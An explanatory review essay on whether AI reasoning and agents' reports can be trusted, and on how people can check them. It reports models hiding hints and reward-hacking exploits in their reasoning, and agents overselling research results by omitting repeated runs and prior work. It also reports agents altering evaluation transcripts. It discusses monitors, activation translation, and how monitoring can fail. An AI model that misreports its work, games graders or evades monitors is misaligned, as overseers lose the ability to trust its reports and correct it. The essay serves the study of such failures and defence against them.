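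Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

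Models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody plants a hint. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the first of two rivers is longer than the second, and later asks whether the second is longer than the first. If the model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time, at least one argument probably justifies an answer the model had already reached. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looks for such contradictions and finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

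Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model has more to write about when a hint conflicts with its own working. If so, people get the least information about outside influences when the answer looks fine. Because the rates vary so much, an average over many kinds of hint, such as the 25% for Claude, is a poor guide to any particular situation.

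*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily an observer can catch problems by reading the reasoning. For example, an agent might write that the manager's praise influenced its choice of supplier but omit that it never opened the other suppliers' quotes. The manager would miss the main problem even if everything the agent wrote was accurate.

Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, made a reasonable case in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" on tests like these. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan complicated cheating without working through the steps in text. On this argument, the hint experiments reveal most about influences too simple to need written reasoning.

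This defence becomes weaker as models learn to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reasoning models were more faithful than the models before them, but the newest ones may be harder to monitor.

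Most users read only the final answer, which can leave out things that the reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Agents' reports on long research jobs show the same gap on a larger scale.

### Write-ups that oversold the results

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the agents' results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen and which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

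Neither agent's method came close to matching the human method. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. Its share was 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements outside the task.

The agents' own write-ups made their work look better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance improve the best score. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a method with no effect will appear to gain that much. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

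Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although these did little, and the write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human invention, which it had probably memorised. Its account did not mention the invention, although the model had searched the code for the invention's name.

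The agents' working transcripts revealed that both models had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In this case the written reasoning contained the fact that the report needed, which supports METR's argument that reading it can be worthwhile. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The effect on someone relying on the write-up is the same in each case, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

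The test used one research task and a few models, so it cannot show how often agents overstate their results in ordinary work. The task also encouraged overstatement, because each agent had to beat a baseline and made little progress. A task such as moving records between databases gives an agent less incentive to overstate its results, though the agent may still report success without checking.

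### Whether people notice false explanations

People tend to accept wrong advice more readily when an accurate explanation comes with it, and false explanations can be even more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged news headlines with help from an AI system. They believed more false headlines and doubted more true ones when the system gave a false explanation than when it only labelled the headline wrongly. The false explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

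Analytical thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled. It helped when an explanation's reasons did not support its conclusion, because people then found it less credible. Self-contradictory explanations had a similar effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. People have no such clue when an argument is coherent but rests on a false claim.

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false explanations of correct advice on 160 people, whereas in the headline experiment the conclusion was false too. The false explanations made people perform worse even while they had the system's help. People also picked up flawed reasoning from them, which hurt their performance once they did the task alone. A manager who is wrongly told that delivery times decided the choice of supplier may lose nothing on this order but use the wrong rule for the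 next one.

These experiments concern explanations of facts and advice. People can compare a news headline with what they already know, but they usually can't check a message like "All 40 tests pass" without opening the log. They may therefore be even worse at detecting false reports of an agent's own actions, but confirming that would require an experiment with planted errors.

### Trust after a false message

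People who discover that a message was false have to decide how much to believe the next one. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard had people drive a friend to hospital in a simulation. A robotic assistant advised them to keep to the speed limit, falsely saying that it had detected police ahead. When people asked why it had given them false information, it responded in one of several ways.

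None of the responses fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I am sorry" that did not admit to deception, probably because people took the false message for a technical error. Among the apologies that admitted deception, the most effective one explained why the assistant had deceived the driver. This is awkward for designers, because the response that restored the most trust also gave people the least information about what had happened.

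In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), people carried out a mission in a game with an artificial teammate that failed to detect an approaching enemy. The teammate then explained the failure, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered more when the teammate also explained the failure. But expressing regret does not make the teammate better at detecting enemies. An explanation such as "My camera cannot see through smoke" at least lets the person predict when the teammate is likely to fail again.

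It is less clear how false messages affect a team's performance. For *Towards Ethical AI* (2022), Schelble, Lopez and colleagues had 40 teams of two people and one autonomous teammate complete three missions. When the teammate acted unethically, people trusted it less, and neither an apology nor a denial restored that trust. The teammate's conduct was unrelated to the team's score. This evidence is only indirect, because the offence was an action and not a false message, but it shows that a loss of trust need not lower performance.

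Losing trust can also be the right response. If checking a report takes 1 minute and acting on a false one wastes 30, checking saves time on average when more than one report in 30, or about 3.3%, is false. An analyst who has found one false report among 40 can reasonably go on without checking. If another turns up among the next ten, the rate rises to two in 50, or 4%, and the analyst should start to check. An apology would not lower that rate, but repairing the database connection that caused both errors would. A correction is therefore most useful when it includes the cause and what the agent or its developers have done about it.

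### Taking the facts from the system

Wrong reports are the easiest of the three failures to prevent, because a program can supply the facts. Ordinary software counts the records in each database and inserts "250" and "150" into the sentence the agent writes. If the count fails, the software can leave the space empty, and the analyst will see that something is missing. This ties the message to the system's state, much as the fuel gauge is tied to the fuel level.

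Software can check announcements too. When an agent says it will back up files before deleting them, the program that carries out its commands can refuse to delete anything until a backup file exists and opens correctly. This works for actions that leave a definite trace. An announcement such as "I'll read the contract carefully" would be much harder to check.

Automatic reports can also reveal omissions if designers choose the right facts to include. In Epoch AI's test, a line generated from the computing log, such as "Best of 12 near-identical runs", would have warned the reader about the inflated scores. But someone has to anticipate that the number of runs will matter. Tests also depend on someone anticipating what to check, and an agent that writes its own tests may write easy ones.

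The agent must also be unable to change the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after a security incident at OpenAI.

### Links to evidence

A report can also link each claim to something a person can inspect, such as a test result, a line in the log or a page of the contract. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) applies this idea to papers written by AI agents. It found that an automated reviewer could not be trusted on its own, and that a review that also considered the files behind each paper exposed three kinds of failure.

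Links help only if someone follows them. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, two of them false. A person who checks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking ten raises the chance to 76%. It is usually better to spend the time checking the few claims that a decision depends on. For instance, before deleting the old database, the analyst needs to check the count of moved records but can ignore a remark about how long the transfer took.

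A link to evidence can support an agent's claim without showing why the agent made its choice. The manager can open supplier B's delivery schedule and confirm that it is faster, but still not know whether speed decided the choice. To test this, the manager could swap the delivery times of suppliers A and B and run the agent again, ideally several times. If it still picks B, delivery time probably did not decide the choice. This is the hint experiment in reverse. It is practical when the agent can easily repeat the choice, but it cannot explain something an agent did once under conditions that nobody can recreate.

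### Translating a model's internal activity

Another approach is to look inside the model. A language model represents information as lists of numbers called activations. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) uses two other models. One describes the activations at a given point in text, and the other tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately, so a description that captures more of the information should score better.

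Translating a model's internal activations into readable text can provide evidence that the model's own report leaves out. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user could have wrongly assumed that the answer came from the tool. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used it in place of the tool's result. A separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported this account.

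The translations can be false. They may name a person or quote a sentence that does not appear in the model's input, although the general theme is more often right. Users can check such details against the input, but they cannot check a claim about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. Repeated claims are more likely to be true, so a theme that appears at many points deserves more weight than a striking detail that appears once.

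The method is also expensive because it produces so much text. Translating a single point in a transcript takes about 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Translating every point of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, and agents' transcripts are often longer. *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* suggests having a smaller, cheaper model check the translations for signs of cheating, which would save people's time but not the expense of producing the translations. It also warns that the method could mislead if models can control their own activations.

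According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been much harder to obtain. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, so a suspicious translation is best used as a reason to check the log or rerun the task.
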